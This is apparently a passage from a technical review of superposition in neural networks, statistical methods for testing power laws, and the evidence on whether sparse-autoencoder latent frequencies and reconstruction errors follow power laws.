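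If neurons mix features because the network lacks room, separating the features will raise the loss, but if the mixing is an accident, better initial weights could avoid it without raising the loss. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer found initial weights and a training method that gave each neuron in a toy network a single feature, and they report that in some limits this did not raise the loss. So to attribute a polysemantic neuron to superposition, researchers have to show that separating its features would raise the loss.

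*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that word identity distorts measures of superposition in language models. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may seem to mix two concepts when it only detects the word.

### Computing with shared neurons

So far the network only stores features and reads them back. A real layer also has to calculate new ones, and Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value, which two neurons can compute exactly:

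$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

One experiment trained a 40-neuron network on 100 features, although a network of that size can handle only 20 without superposition. Each neuron served one feature when the features were common. But when each feature was active in only one input in a thousand, every neuron was highly polysemantic, and the network computed useful approximations for more features than it had neurons.

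One trick the trained network used was to share a neuron unequally between two features, A and B. The neuron receives A with weight 2 and B with weight −½, and passes its value to A's output with weight ½ and to B's output with weight 2. When A is 1, A's output is correctly 1, but B's output wrongly receives 4. When B is −1, B's output is correctly 1, and A's output receives only 0.25. A second neuron pushes B's output below zero whenever A is active, so the final ReLU removes the error.

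In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a layer that takes m yes-or-no features and computes, for every pair, whether both are present. The layer needs about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. By that formula, 100 neurons would handle the nearly 500,000 pairs among 1,000 features.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Storing them can take as few as log m′. If we ignore the constants, a million features need about 14 neurons for storage and 3,700 for computation. This doesn't contradict Hänni and colleagues, because computing all the pairs is a single fixed task. The lower bound applies to families of tasks, such as computing an arbitrary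 selection of pairs, where the weights have to specify the selection. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of weights is a good guide to how many features a network can compute, so superposition saves neurons much more than it saves weights.

Mathematicians designed these networks, and training may not produce them. One toy network seemed to have become such a network through training, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) disputes that interpretation.

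### Evidence from real networks

Elhage and colleagues give several observations from real networks that fit their model. Clean and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer, as in the toy networks. In language models, many neurons look meaningful in the texts that activate them most but respond to unrelated things at lower strength, and neurons in the toy network for absolute values do the same. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, later layers have more polysemantic neurons. The model predicts this if later features are rarer, as a floppy ear is rarer than an edge, but they assume this rarity and do not measure it. Incidental collisions could produce some of the same patterns. All these observations were known before the model, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

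A second argument for superposition is that models can distinguish too many people, places and facts for each to have its own dimension. Language models can recognise people whose names make up fewer than one in a million tokens. But a model can distinguish more things than it has features. In the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues, for example, 12 yes-or-no attributes describe 4,096 words in 12 dimensions, without superposition. The argument works only if many of those people, places and facts have their own directions that other features can't account for.

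An interpretable dictionary from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is compatible with superposition but doesn't establish it. Researchers routinely find thousands of latents that they can interpret, many more than the activation has dimensions. However, they choose the size of the dictionary, so its size is weak evidence of how many features the model has. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

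The toy model makes two predictions that researchers can test on larger networks. The first is that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. Because features interfere with each other, small amounts of many irrelevant features can add up to a false reading of an important one. In the toy networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Researchers have since proposed superposition as a cause of adversarial vulnerability in larger networks, but Elhage and colleagues point out that there are compelling explanations that don't involve it. The second prediction is that networks with more dimensions have less interference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses this to explain why larger language models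 have lower loss.

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that the 2022 experiments also left out overfitting. The toy networks were trained on unlimited fresh examples, so they could never memorise their training data. Real networks can memorise theirs, and the memorised examples might compete with general features for the same space.

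A direct test would predict how much superposition a layer should have and then measure it. The prediction requires two curves, one for how often each feature is active and one for how much each matters to the loss. Elhage and colleagues write that, if the toy model is right, these are the most important properties of the problem, and that how to estimate them in real networks is an open question.

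## How can a power law be told from other heavy-tailed distributions?

The toy model of superposition requires two curves, one of which is how often each feature is active. If feature frequencies followed a power law, a single exponent would describe that curve for thousands of features. But many curves look like power laws on a graph, and the usual evidence for them is weak. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the standard procedure for checking.

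A quantity x follows a power-law distribution if its probability density is

$$p(x) = \frac{\alpha-1}{x_{\min}}\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}, \qquad x \ge x_{\min}$$

where α is the exponent and x_min is a lower cutoff. Some cutoff is necessary, because x to the power −α grows without limit as x approaches zero. In practice the power law usually describes only the largest values, known as the tail.

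### Straight lines and high R²

Of the other distributions that look nearly straight on logarithmic axes, the most troublesome is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of x follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The logarithm of its density is

$$\ln p(x) = -\ln x - \frac{(\ln x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

On a log-log graph, a lognormal density is a parabola whose slope changes by 2.3/σ² for every factor of ten in x, where σ is the standard deviation of ln x. If σ is large, the bend is hard to see.

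Clauset and colleagues use a lognormal with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2 in several of their tests. On log-log axes, its slope goes from −1.6 at x = 15 to −3.3 at x = 15,000, so the supposed exponent doubles. Yet a straight line fitted to evenly spaced points on this curve has an R² of 0.99. Almost any curve that falls steadily over a wide range will give a similar R². A low R² would be evidence against a power law, but R² is rarely low, whatever the true distribution.

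Fitting a line can also give the wrong exponent when the data do follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 and tried to recover it:

| Method | Whole-number data | Continuous data |
|---|---|---|
| Line through a histogram, equal bins | 1.5 | 1.39 |
| Line through a histogram, widening bins | 1.5 | 1.19 |
| Line through a plot of value against rank | 2.57 | 2.49 |
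| Maximum likelihood | 2.49 | 2.50 |

The histograms give poor estimates because many bins in the far tail contain one value or none, which distorts the slope. The rank plot does better, but its points are not independent, since the count of values above one point includes all those above the next. The usual error formula ignores this. For the whole-number data, the rank-plot fit gave 2.570 ± 0.006, about twelve standard errors from the true value. Virkar and Clauset (2014), in *Power-Law Distributions in Binned Empirical Data*, found similar biases when only the bin counts are available, and developed a maximum-likelihood method for that case.

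### Estimating the exponent

Maximum likelihood picks the exponent that makes the observed values most probable. For n values at or above the cutoff, the logarithm of their joint probability is

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_i \left[\ln\frac{\alpha-1}{x_{\min}} - \alpha\,\ln\frac{x_i}{x_{\min}}\right]$$

Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives the estimate, and the sharpness of the peak gives an approximate standard error:

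$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(x_i/x_{\min})}, \qquad \text{s.e.} \approx \frac{\hat\alpha-1}{\sqrt n}$$

For the five values 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 10, with a cutoff of 1, the logarithms are 0, 0.405, 0.693, 1.386 and 2.303, which add up to 4.787. The estimated exponent is 1 + 5/4.787 = 2.04, and the standard error is 1.04/√5 = 0.47.

We can conclude little from five values except that the exponent is not very large. The standard error is an approximation for large samples, but an exact interval can be calculated because the logarithm of x/x_min follows an exponential distribution. The 95 per cent interval for α runs from about 1.3 to 3.1, which excludes hardly any of the exponents measured in practice, since these typically lie between 2 and 3. The estimate also tends to be too high in small samples. If the true exponent were 2, the average estimate from five values would be 2.25. Clauset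 and colleagues suggest at least 50 values as a rule of thumb.

The five values also do not show that a power law is the right form. The formula uses only the sum of their logarithms, so it returns 2.04 for any five values with the same product, including five copies of 2.6.

Counts, such as the number of tokens on which a feature is active, need a different formula because they are whole numbers. Subtracting ½ from x_min inside the logarithm of the continuous formula gives a good approximation when x_min is at least about 6. Using the continuous formula unchanged can give a badly wrong exponent, such as the 4.46 it gave for the whole-number data in the table.

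### Two exponents for the same data

Researchers often report how frequency falls with rank, as Zipf did for words, and the exponent of a rank plot is not α. Under a power law, the share of values that are at least x is (x/x_min) to the power −(α − 1). The item with value x therefore has rank

$$r \approx n\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \propto r^{-1/(\alpha-1)}$$

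The rank exponent z and the density exponent α are related by z = 1/(α − 1), or α = 1 + 1/z. Zipf's law, with z = 1, corresponds to α = 2. A steeper rank plot means a smaller density exponent, so z = 2 gives α = 1.5, while z = ½ gives α = 3. Two papers can report exponents of 1 and 2 for the same word counts and agree, if the first reports z and the second reports α.

### Choosing the cutoff and testing the fit

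If the cutoff is too low, the fit includes values that don't follow the power law, and the exponent comes out wrong. If it is too high, the researcher throws away good data. Many researchers simply look for the point where the graph starts to look straight. Clauset and colleagues replace this judgement with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the share of the data that is at least x and the share that the fitted curve predicts:

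$$D = \max_{x\ge x_{\min}} |S(x) - P(x)|$$

In the five-value example, 80 per cent of the values lie above 1, but the curve predicts 100 per cent, so D is 0.2. The procedure fits an exponent for every possible cutoff and keeps the cutoff with the smallest D. In tests on artificial data, it worked well when about 1,000 or more values lay above the true cutoff.

The chosen cutoff can exclude most of the data. *Moby Dick* contains 18,855 different words, but the fitted power law covers only the 2,958 or so that Melville used at least seven times. The power law fitted to the populations of US towns and cities covers 580 of 19,447.

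The best-fitting power law may still fit badly. To find out, Clauset and colleagues compare D for the real data with its value for artificial data that do follow the law:

1. Generate a data set of the original size. Draw the tail values from the fitted power law, and pick the rest at random from the observed values below the cutoff.
2. Fit a new cutoff and exponent to this artificial set, and calculate its D.
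3. Repeat this about 2,500 times, which makes the result accurate to about two decimal places.
4. Count the share of artificial sets whose D is larger than the real one. This is the p-value.

Step 2 is essential because a curve fitted to a data set lies closer to it than the true curve does. Comparing the artificial sets with the original curve would therefore make that curve seem to fit the real data better than it does.

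Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. A higher p-value means only that the test hasn't ruled out a power law, and with small samples it rules out very little. With 100 values, data from exponential and lognormal distributions usually passed the test.

### Comparing the alternatives

The last step compares the power law with other distributions fitted to the same tail. Apart from the lognormal, the main candidates are the exponential, the stretched exponential and the power law with an upper cutoff. A stretched exponential contains the term e to the power −λx^β, which falls more slowly than an exponential if β is below 1. The cutoff multiplies the power law by e to the power −λx, so the distribution follows the power law up to about x = 1/λ and then falls quickly.

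The comparison uses the log-likelihood ratio

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_i \left[\ln p_1(x_i) - \ln p_2(x_i)\right]$$

If p₁ is the power law, a positive value favours it. Chance can produce either sign when the two fits are about equally good, so the test also estimates how much the ratio would vary from sample to sample. A small p-value here means the sign is reliable. The power law with a cutoff is treated differently because it includes the pure power law as the case λ = 0. It therefore always fits at least as well, and the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

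For the five values above, the best-fitting exponential has λ = 0.37. The log-likelihood ratio is 0.40 in favour of the power law, so the data are only 1.5 times as probable under the power law as under the exponential (p = 0.77). The data can't distinguish the two. But the power law predicts that about one value in 120 will exceed 100, while the exponential predicts fewer than one in a quadrillion.

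Any extrapolation beyond the data therefore depends on the choice of distribution. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, ran the procedure on a little over 150 groups of related cyber-insurance claims and found a power law plausible. They used it to estimate that an event 100 times as large as the largest in their data would occur about once every 206 years. With so few events, that estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the power law continues beyond the data.

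### The results for 24 supposed power laws

Clauset and colleagues applied their procedure to 24 data sets that somebody had claimed to follow a power law, from earthquakes to surnames. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. The seven failures included earthquake intensities, personal wealth and links to websites. After the comparisons, they sorted the data sets by the support for a pure power law:

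| Support for a pure power law | Data sets |
|---|---|
| Good | 1 (words in *Moby Dick*) |
| Moderate, other distributions also plausible | 10 |
| Power law with an upper cutoff clearly better | 10 |
| None | 3 |

The test could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24 data sets, the sizes of files sent over the web, and the power law also fit that data set poorly.

Word frequencies are the only one of the 24 cases labelled "good", and even there the evidence for a power law is weaker than the label suggests. Clauset and colleagues write that none of the alternatives carries any weight, but their own comparison with the lognormal has a p-value of 0.69, so the data favour neither distribution. Gillespie (2014), in *Fitting heavy tailed distributions*, repeated the analysis with separate software and got 0.682. The tests do rule out an exponential and a stretched exponential. A power law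 therefore describes the more common words well, but a lognormal describes them about as well.

### The dispute over scale-free networks

Researchers have argued most about power laws in the study of networks such as the web, friendships and interacting proteins (not neural networks). Network scientists call a network scale-free if the number of links each node has, called its degree, follows a power law. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert found this pattern in three networks and attributed it to preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Many researchers came to regard scale-free structure as nearly universal.

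Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, compared the power law with other distributions on 927 network data sets. The lognormal fitted better than the power law in 45 per cent of them, and the test was inconclusive in another 43 per cent. Even the exponential, which has a thin tail, fitted better than the power law about as often as it fitted worse.

Because researchers use "scale-free" in different senses, Broido and Clauset set several standards. The main ones, in simplified form, were:

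| Standard | Requirement | Share of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Super-weak | No alternative beats the power law | 52% |
| Weakest | The power law passes the goodness-of-fit test | 33% |
| Weak | Also more than 50 nodes in the tail | 24% |
| Strong | Also an exponent between 2 and 3, and no alternative does better | 11% |
| Strongest | Much the same, but for nearly all versions of the network | 4% |

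A data set can contain several versions of a network, such as one for incoming links and one for outgoing links. Most of the standards require at least half of these versions to pass.

Critics replied that these criteria were too strict. *Neuronal Graphs*, a primer for neuroscientists, notes that the tiny share of scale-free networks depends on a strict definition. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, argues that the topic need not be controversial if researchers adjust their terminology. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) uses a looser definition, under which the distribution is regularly varying:

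$$p(x) \propto L(x)\,x^{-\alpha}$$

The factor L(x) can be any function whose relative change between x and a fixed multiple of x, such as 2x, shrinks to zero as x grows. If L(x) is 1 + 10/x, for example, it doubles the density at x = 10 but adds only 1 per cent at x = 1,000. So a distribution can be far from a straight line on a log-log plot among ordinary nodes and still count as a power law. This suits real data better, since nobody expects a clean law at every scale. But the definition concerns only what happens as x grows without limit, so no finite data set can show whether a distribution meets it.

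The complaint is somewhat justified for the strictest standards. When Broido and Clauset dropped the required range for the exponent and the comparison with the upper-cutoff form, the share of data sets that met the strong standard rose from 11 to 23 per cent, mostly because they dropped the range. The complaint is less justified for the lower standards, since two-thirds of the data sets failed the simple goodness-of-fit test even though the procedure chooses the lower cutoff that suits the power law best. The method also correctly recognised artificial networks grown by preferential attachment.

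### Correlated data and very large samples

The goodness-of-fit test assumes that the values are independent. In *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, Gerlach and Altmann (2019) showed that it can reject a true power law when the values are correlated. They built a random process in which each value depends on the one before, but the values follow an exact power law in the long run. The standard test rejected the power law almost every time. A correlated sample acts like a smaller independent sample, so it strays further from the true curve than the test allows for.

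To correct for this, they estimate how far apart two observations must be to be independent, and divide the sample size by that distance. They then shuffle the data, draw a sample of the reduced size and run the usual test on it. In the artificial example the distance was 407, so 100,000 values counted as about 245 independent ones. On samples of that size the test wrongly rejected the power law 5 per cent of the time, which is the intended rate.

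Gerlach and Altmann also applied the method to four real data sets, each with a different proposed law. The standard test rejected all four. With the smaller samples, the laws for earthquake magnitudes and for the gaps between repeated words were not rejected. The result for Zipf's law in James Joyce's *Ulysses* was uncertain, and the power law for links between parts of the Internet was still rejected. As they acknowledge, failing to reject a law is only weak evidence for it. The 59,555 earthquakes were equivalent to only about 75 independent ones, and a sample of that size is rarely enough to distinguish one distribution from another. Feature frequencies have the same problem, because neighbouring tokens come from the same text and often share a topic.

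As Altmann (2024) points out in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, no real quantity follows a simple formula exactly, so with enough independent values any deviation becomes statistically significant. For *Moby Dick*, D was 0.008, a gap that chance easily produces with 2,958 words. With a hundred times as many words above the same cutoff, chance gaps would be about a tenth as large, and a gap of 0.008 would be enough to reject the power law.

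The p-value therefore depends on the size of the misfit and the amount of data, so a researcher should also report the misfit. A test on modern measurements would reject Kepler's third law, because the planets depart from it by about 0.1 per cent, but the law is still an excellent approximation. Altmann concludes that most of the long-running disputes over statistical laws come from differences in method and interpretation rather than from new findings.

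### Distributions and relations

Altmann also distinguishes two kinds of statistical law, both of which can be power laws. The first describes a distribution, meaning how often each value of a single quantity occurs. For example, Felix Auerbach noticed in 1913 that a German city's population was roughly that of the largest city divided by its rank. Dresden, the sixth largest, had about 1/6.22 of Berlin's population. The second kind relates two quantities. For example, the economic output of American cities grows roughly as population to the power 1.12, so a city twice as large produces about 2.2 times as much.

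The procedure above applies to feature frequencies because they form a distribution. The relation between a network's size and its loss needs different tests. Researchers choose which sizes to train, so the sizes have no distribution to fit, and the maximum-likelihood formula and the test based on D don't apply. Fitting a line to the logarithms of size and loss is reasonable if the errors in the measured losses are independent and are a similar proportion of the loss at each size. The evidence for a power law is then that the slope stays the same across the whole range of sizes and that the line predicts the loss of networks outside it.

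Often the loss has a floor that it never goes below, which complicates the fit. Suppose that networks of size 1, 2, 4 and 8 have losses of 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125. After we subtract a floor of 2, the remainders are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, an exact power law with an exponent of −1. If we had assumed a floor of 1.9, the best-fit line on a log-log plot would give an exponent of −0.76, and R² would still be 0.995. The floor is an extra free parameter, and a small error in it can change the exponent a lot. To trust the exponent, we need more sizes or an independent estimate of the floor.

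### Many causes, one law

Even if a data set passes every test, we can infer little about the cause, because very different processes produce the same power law. Zipf's law is the clearest example.

One process is random typing. Imagine a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, and a monkey that hits all 27 keys equally often. Any particular word of length L requires L letters and a space, so its probability is proportional to 27 to the power −L. There are 26 to the power L words of that length, and all the shorter words are more common, so its rank is roughly proportional to 26 to the power L. Combining the two gives

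$$\text{frequency} \propto r^{-\ln 27/\ln 26} \approx r^{-1.01}$$

This is almost exactly Zipf's law, although the text has no grammar or meaning.

*Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2014) offers a more general explanation. Under Zipf's law, the words ranked 11 to 100 make up about the same share of a text as those ranked 101 to 1,000, because there are ten times as many words in the second group and each is about a tenth as common. Aitchison and colleagues prove that Zipf's law holds if and only if this balance extends across the whole range of word frequencies, so that a word picked at random from the text is equally likely to have any log-probability.

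A hidden variable can produce such an even spread by mixing narrower distributions. In language, that variable could be the part of speech. Nouns are numerous and mostly rare, while words like "the" and "this" are few and very common. The words in any one part of speech cover only a limited range of frequencies and don't follow Zipf's law, but the whole vocabulary does.

When each observation has many parts, a hidden variable almost always produces Zipf's law. Suppose an observation is a string of n yes-or-no values, and a hidden variable sets the chance of "yes" for the whole string. Changing the hidden variable shifts the log-probability of a typical string by an amount proportional to n. The random variation in log-probability between strings with the same hidden value grows only as the square root of n. For large n, the hidden variable therefore spreads the log-probabilities over a very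 wide range, and Zipf's law follows under mild conditions. The law fails if the range has large gaps, or if every part of the string has its own independent hidden variable.

Some physicists proposed that recordings of brain cells follow Zipf's law because the brain is at a critical point, the state in which a material is about to change phase. But hidden variables in the recordings, such as the time since a stimulus, could also produce the law, so it is weak evidence for their proposal.

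To choose between mechanisms, researchers have to test what else each one predicts. Random typing would make all words of the same length equally common, but in English "the" is far more frequent than "ebb". The hidden-variable account predicts that log-frequency should vary much less within a single part of speech than across all words. Aitchison and colleagues found that differences between parts of speech account for 58 per cent of the variance in log-frequency. The remaining 42 per cent is variation within parts of speech, which needs another explanation.

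## Do feature frequencies and dictionary errors follow power laws?

To estimate how often features occur, researchers run an SAE over sample text and record the share of tokens on which each latent is active. They then rank the latents by frequency and plot frequency against rank, as Zipf did for words. The plot shows latents, which may not match the language model's features.

### How often latents are active

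Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, made such a plot for SAEs trained on GPT-2. The SAEs are the work of a team at OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Ayonrinde fitted a Zipf curve with a shift β, so that the frequency of the latent with rank i is

$$f_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

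For activations of GPT-2's size, α was about 1.0 and β about 6.8. The curve had an R² of 0.982 overall and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000, but it fit the rarest latents poorly.

The shift is necessary because a latent can't be active on more than 100 per cent of tokens. Suppose an SAE has 32,768 latents, with 32 active on each token. Under an exact Zipf's law, the most common latent would be active 2.9 times per token. With β at 6.8, it would be active on 49 per cent of tokens. That is close to what Gao and colleagues saw in their GPT-2 SAEs, where the two most common latents, which both track a token's position in the text, were active on about 40 and 35 per cent of tokens.

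Ayonrinde also used the curve to train SAEs. Each latent has a quota of tokens in every batch and is active on the tokens that match it best. The quotas can be equal or follow the Zipf curve. When the language model ran on the SAE's reconstructions, Zipf quotas preserved its performance better than equal quotas did, by more than 10 percentage points on the usual scale. This is good evidence that features are not all equally common, though few people would have expected them to be. Lognormal quotas might have done as well, but Ayonrinde doesn't report trying them. The latents of an SAE with Zipf quotas also have Zipf frequencies by construction, so those frequencies aren't evidence for the law.

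Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a "dictionary power law". They trained SAEs with about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents on the second layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and ran them on 100,000 new tokens. They then fitted straight lines to the logarithms of three quantities:

| Quantity, sorted by rank | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
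| Share of tokens on which a latent is active | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0.868 to 0.887 |
| Mean squared activation of a latent | −1.03 to −1.27 | 0.741 to 0.857 |
| Eigenvalues of the covariance of the decoder's directions | −0.54 to −0.72 | 0.916 to 0.922 |

The frequencies follow the line in the middle of the range but fall far below it for the rarest latents. Peter and Søgaard call the results strong evidence for the law because the pattern recurs at all three sizes. But an R² below 0.9 is poor for this kind of plot, where even lognormal data can reach 0.99.

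### The tests nobody ran

Peter and Søgaard report only the regression. They did not estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, choose a cutoff by a stated rule, test the goodness of fit or compare the power law with other distributions. A maximum-likelihood fit could give a different exponent, and a cutoff would show how many latents the law covers. With tens of thousands of latents, a goodness-of-fit test would probably reject any simple formula, so comparing the power law with a lognormal matters most.

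A lognormal distribution of frequencies would by itself produce the drop among the rarest latents. If the natural logarithm of frequency has a standard deviation of 1.75, for example, the slope on a log-log plot of frequency against rank is −0.7 at 1 per cent of the way down the ranking from the most common latent, −1.0 at 10 per cent, −2.2 at 50 per cent and about −9 at 90 per cent. A line fitted to the upper middle of this curve would give an exponent near −1, with a sharp decline below the line in the tail.

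Gao and colleagues counted activations in their SAEs over 15 million tokens and found that the frequencies are approximately lognormal, meaning their logarithms are approximately Gaussian. Another researcher described SAEs from the same project as Zipfian, but nobody in either group compared the two fits. For mean squared activation, Gao and colleagues thought the logarithms looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails. If so, mean squared activation would have a true power-law upper tail, where the most important latents are.

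The sample could also cause part of the drop. If Peter and Søgaard's 100,000 tokens came from whole passages of 512 tokens, they cover only about 200 passages. A latent for a rare topic may be active dozens of times in one passage and in none of the others, so many such latents would look rarer than they are.

The exponent isn't stable across studies either. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) measured it in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope was −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. These SAEs differ from Peter and Søgaard's in design and training data, and the fits cover different ranges, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the different exponents.

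The evidence from search models is looser. Clavié and colleagues treated latents as words and ranked documents with BM25, a standard formula that gives rare words more weight. They describe the latents' statistics as approximately Zipfian, and BM25 matched or beat the original models' own scoring on the single-vector search models they tried. But BM25 requires only that some terms be much rarer than others, not that their frequencies follow a particular exponent.

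### How the error falls with more latents

For dictionary scaling laws, unlike frequencies, a regression is a reasonable method. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They fixed the number of active latents per token, k, and varied the total number, n. The error is the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. Their fit is

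$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k\,\ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. For any fixed k, this is a power of n plus a constant floor. The exponent of n is β_n + γ ln k, which gives

| Active latents per token | Exponent of n | Floor | Growth in n that halves the part above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
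| 32 | −0.16 | 0.20 | 71 times |
| 64 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 37 times |
| 128 | −0.22 | 0.18 | 23 times |
| 256 | −0.25 | 0.17 | 16 times |

These exponents are small. If the error falls as n^(−0.15), where n is the number of latents, halving it takes about 100 times as many latents (2^(1/0.15)).

The formula's six constants hold only for one layer of one model. Larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error and had a worse exponent. Scaling was steeper for SAEs that fix k than for those that use a ReLU and a penalty. The law also fails when k approaches the width of the activation. In GPT-2, whose activations have 768 numbers, SAEs with k = 512 learned many latents that are active much of the time, and adding latents hardly helped.

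Gao and colleagues also fitted the error against computation C, measured as a fraction of the computation used to train GPT-4. The conference version, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), gives

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

An SAE trained with a billionth of the computation used to train GPT-4 has a reconstruction error of 0.41, and one trained with a hundred-thousandth has an error of 0.24. Some error would remain however much computation was used, and halving the rest takes about 3,800 times as much computation. The smallest SAEs did not fit this trend.

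Anthropic had already applied this approach to a four-layer transformer in the April 2024 issue of its *Circuits Updates*. The researchers varied the number of latents and training steps, looking for the combination with the lowest loss at each level of computation. Their loss is the squared error plus five times the sparsity penalty, so its exponent isn't comparable with Gao and colleagues'. They warn that the details probably depend on the model and the layer, and that at large scale a lower loss may no longer mean more useful latents.

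A month later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reported that the loss of SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet fell "approximately according to a power law" as computation increased. They used the trend to plan a dictionary of 34 million latents. About 65 per cent of its latents were dead, meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2 per cent in their dictionary of one million. The dictionary size n in a scaling law can therefore be much larger than the number of latents an SAE uses, although Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7 per cent in an SAE with 16 million latents.

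O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found similar exponents for SAEs trained on OpenAI's embeddings of about 425,000 scientific abstracts, with one vector per abstract. The error fell as n to the power −0.12 to −0.18, and it fell faster for larger k, as in GPT-4. The fits have R² above 0.93, but the largest SAE was only 4.5 times the size of the smallest. Over that range, a power law with exponent −0.15 lowers the error by just 20 per cent, and many other curves would fit about as well.

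### More latents, more data?

Larger dictionaries also take longer to train. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. A hundred times as many latents would therefore need about 20 times as many tokens. Computation grows with the number of latents times the number of tokens, so it would increase about 2,000-fold. They note that this trend has to break eventually, because each latent would receive less and less training signal.

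Most of those tokens may not need to be new. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov reported that an SAE's quality depends mainly on how many different activations it is trained on. Beyond a fairly small number, fresh activations helped little, and repeating the stored ones worked equally well. The team fitted a scaling law for the trade-off between variety and repetition, and checked it on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models at several depths, with three SAE designs. The storage needed fell by a factor of 8 to 64 with negligible loss of quality.

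So a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the small exponents. But an average over tokens gives little weight to rare features. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens will usually be missing from a store of 10 million, and the SAE can't learn it from repeated passes over the same tokens.

### The error that doesn't shrink

Gao and colleagues' fits were much better with an error floor than without one. They had at first expected no floor, because an SAE with enough latents could have a latent for every possible direction and reconstruct any activation with only one of them active, though we would learn nothing about the model from such a dictionary.

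They suggest that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured ones are extremely hard to compress. To test this, they trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions. With n latents, the error fell as n to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2's activations. For the noise, ten times as many latents remove only 9 per cent of the error, and halving it would take more than 30 million times as many. The error from noise is therefore nearly constant over the range of sizes that researchers can train.

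The height of the floor is uncertain. The fit against computation gives 0.09. The fit against n and k gives 0.17 to 0.20 for the values of k in the table, and no usable k would lower it to 0.09. The floor strongly affects any forecast. With 131,072 latents and k = 32, the formula gives an error of 0.42, nearly half of which is the floor. Halving that total error would take roughly a hundred million times as many latents.

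The remaining error also affects the language model's performance. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of its training compute.

### A derivation from feature frequencies

Michaud and colleagues explain the power law with a model of how an SAE divides its latents among features, adapted from Ari Brill's 2024 model of how neural networks divide their capacity. In the simplest version, feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, always at strength 1. The features are orthogonal, and a single latent captures a feature completely. Whenever a feature is present, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent, and only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one.

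With N latents, the best choice is to capture the N most common features. The expected loss is then

$$\lambda\sum_{i\le N} p_i + \sum_{i>N} p_i \;=\; \lambda\sum_i p_i + (1-\lambda)\sum_{i>N} p_i$$

Only the last sum depends on N. If the frequencies follow a power law, pᵢ = c·i^−(1+a) with a above zero, we can replace the sum with an integral:

$$\sum_{i>N} c\,i^{-(1+a)} \approx \int_N^\infty c\,x^{-(1+a)}\,dx = \frac{c}{a}\,N^{-a}$$

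So the loss falls as N to the power −a, which makes the two candidate laws equivalent. An error exponent of 0.15 would mean that feature frequencies fall as rank to the power −1.15, slightly steeper than Zipf's law.

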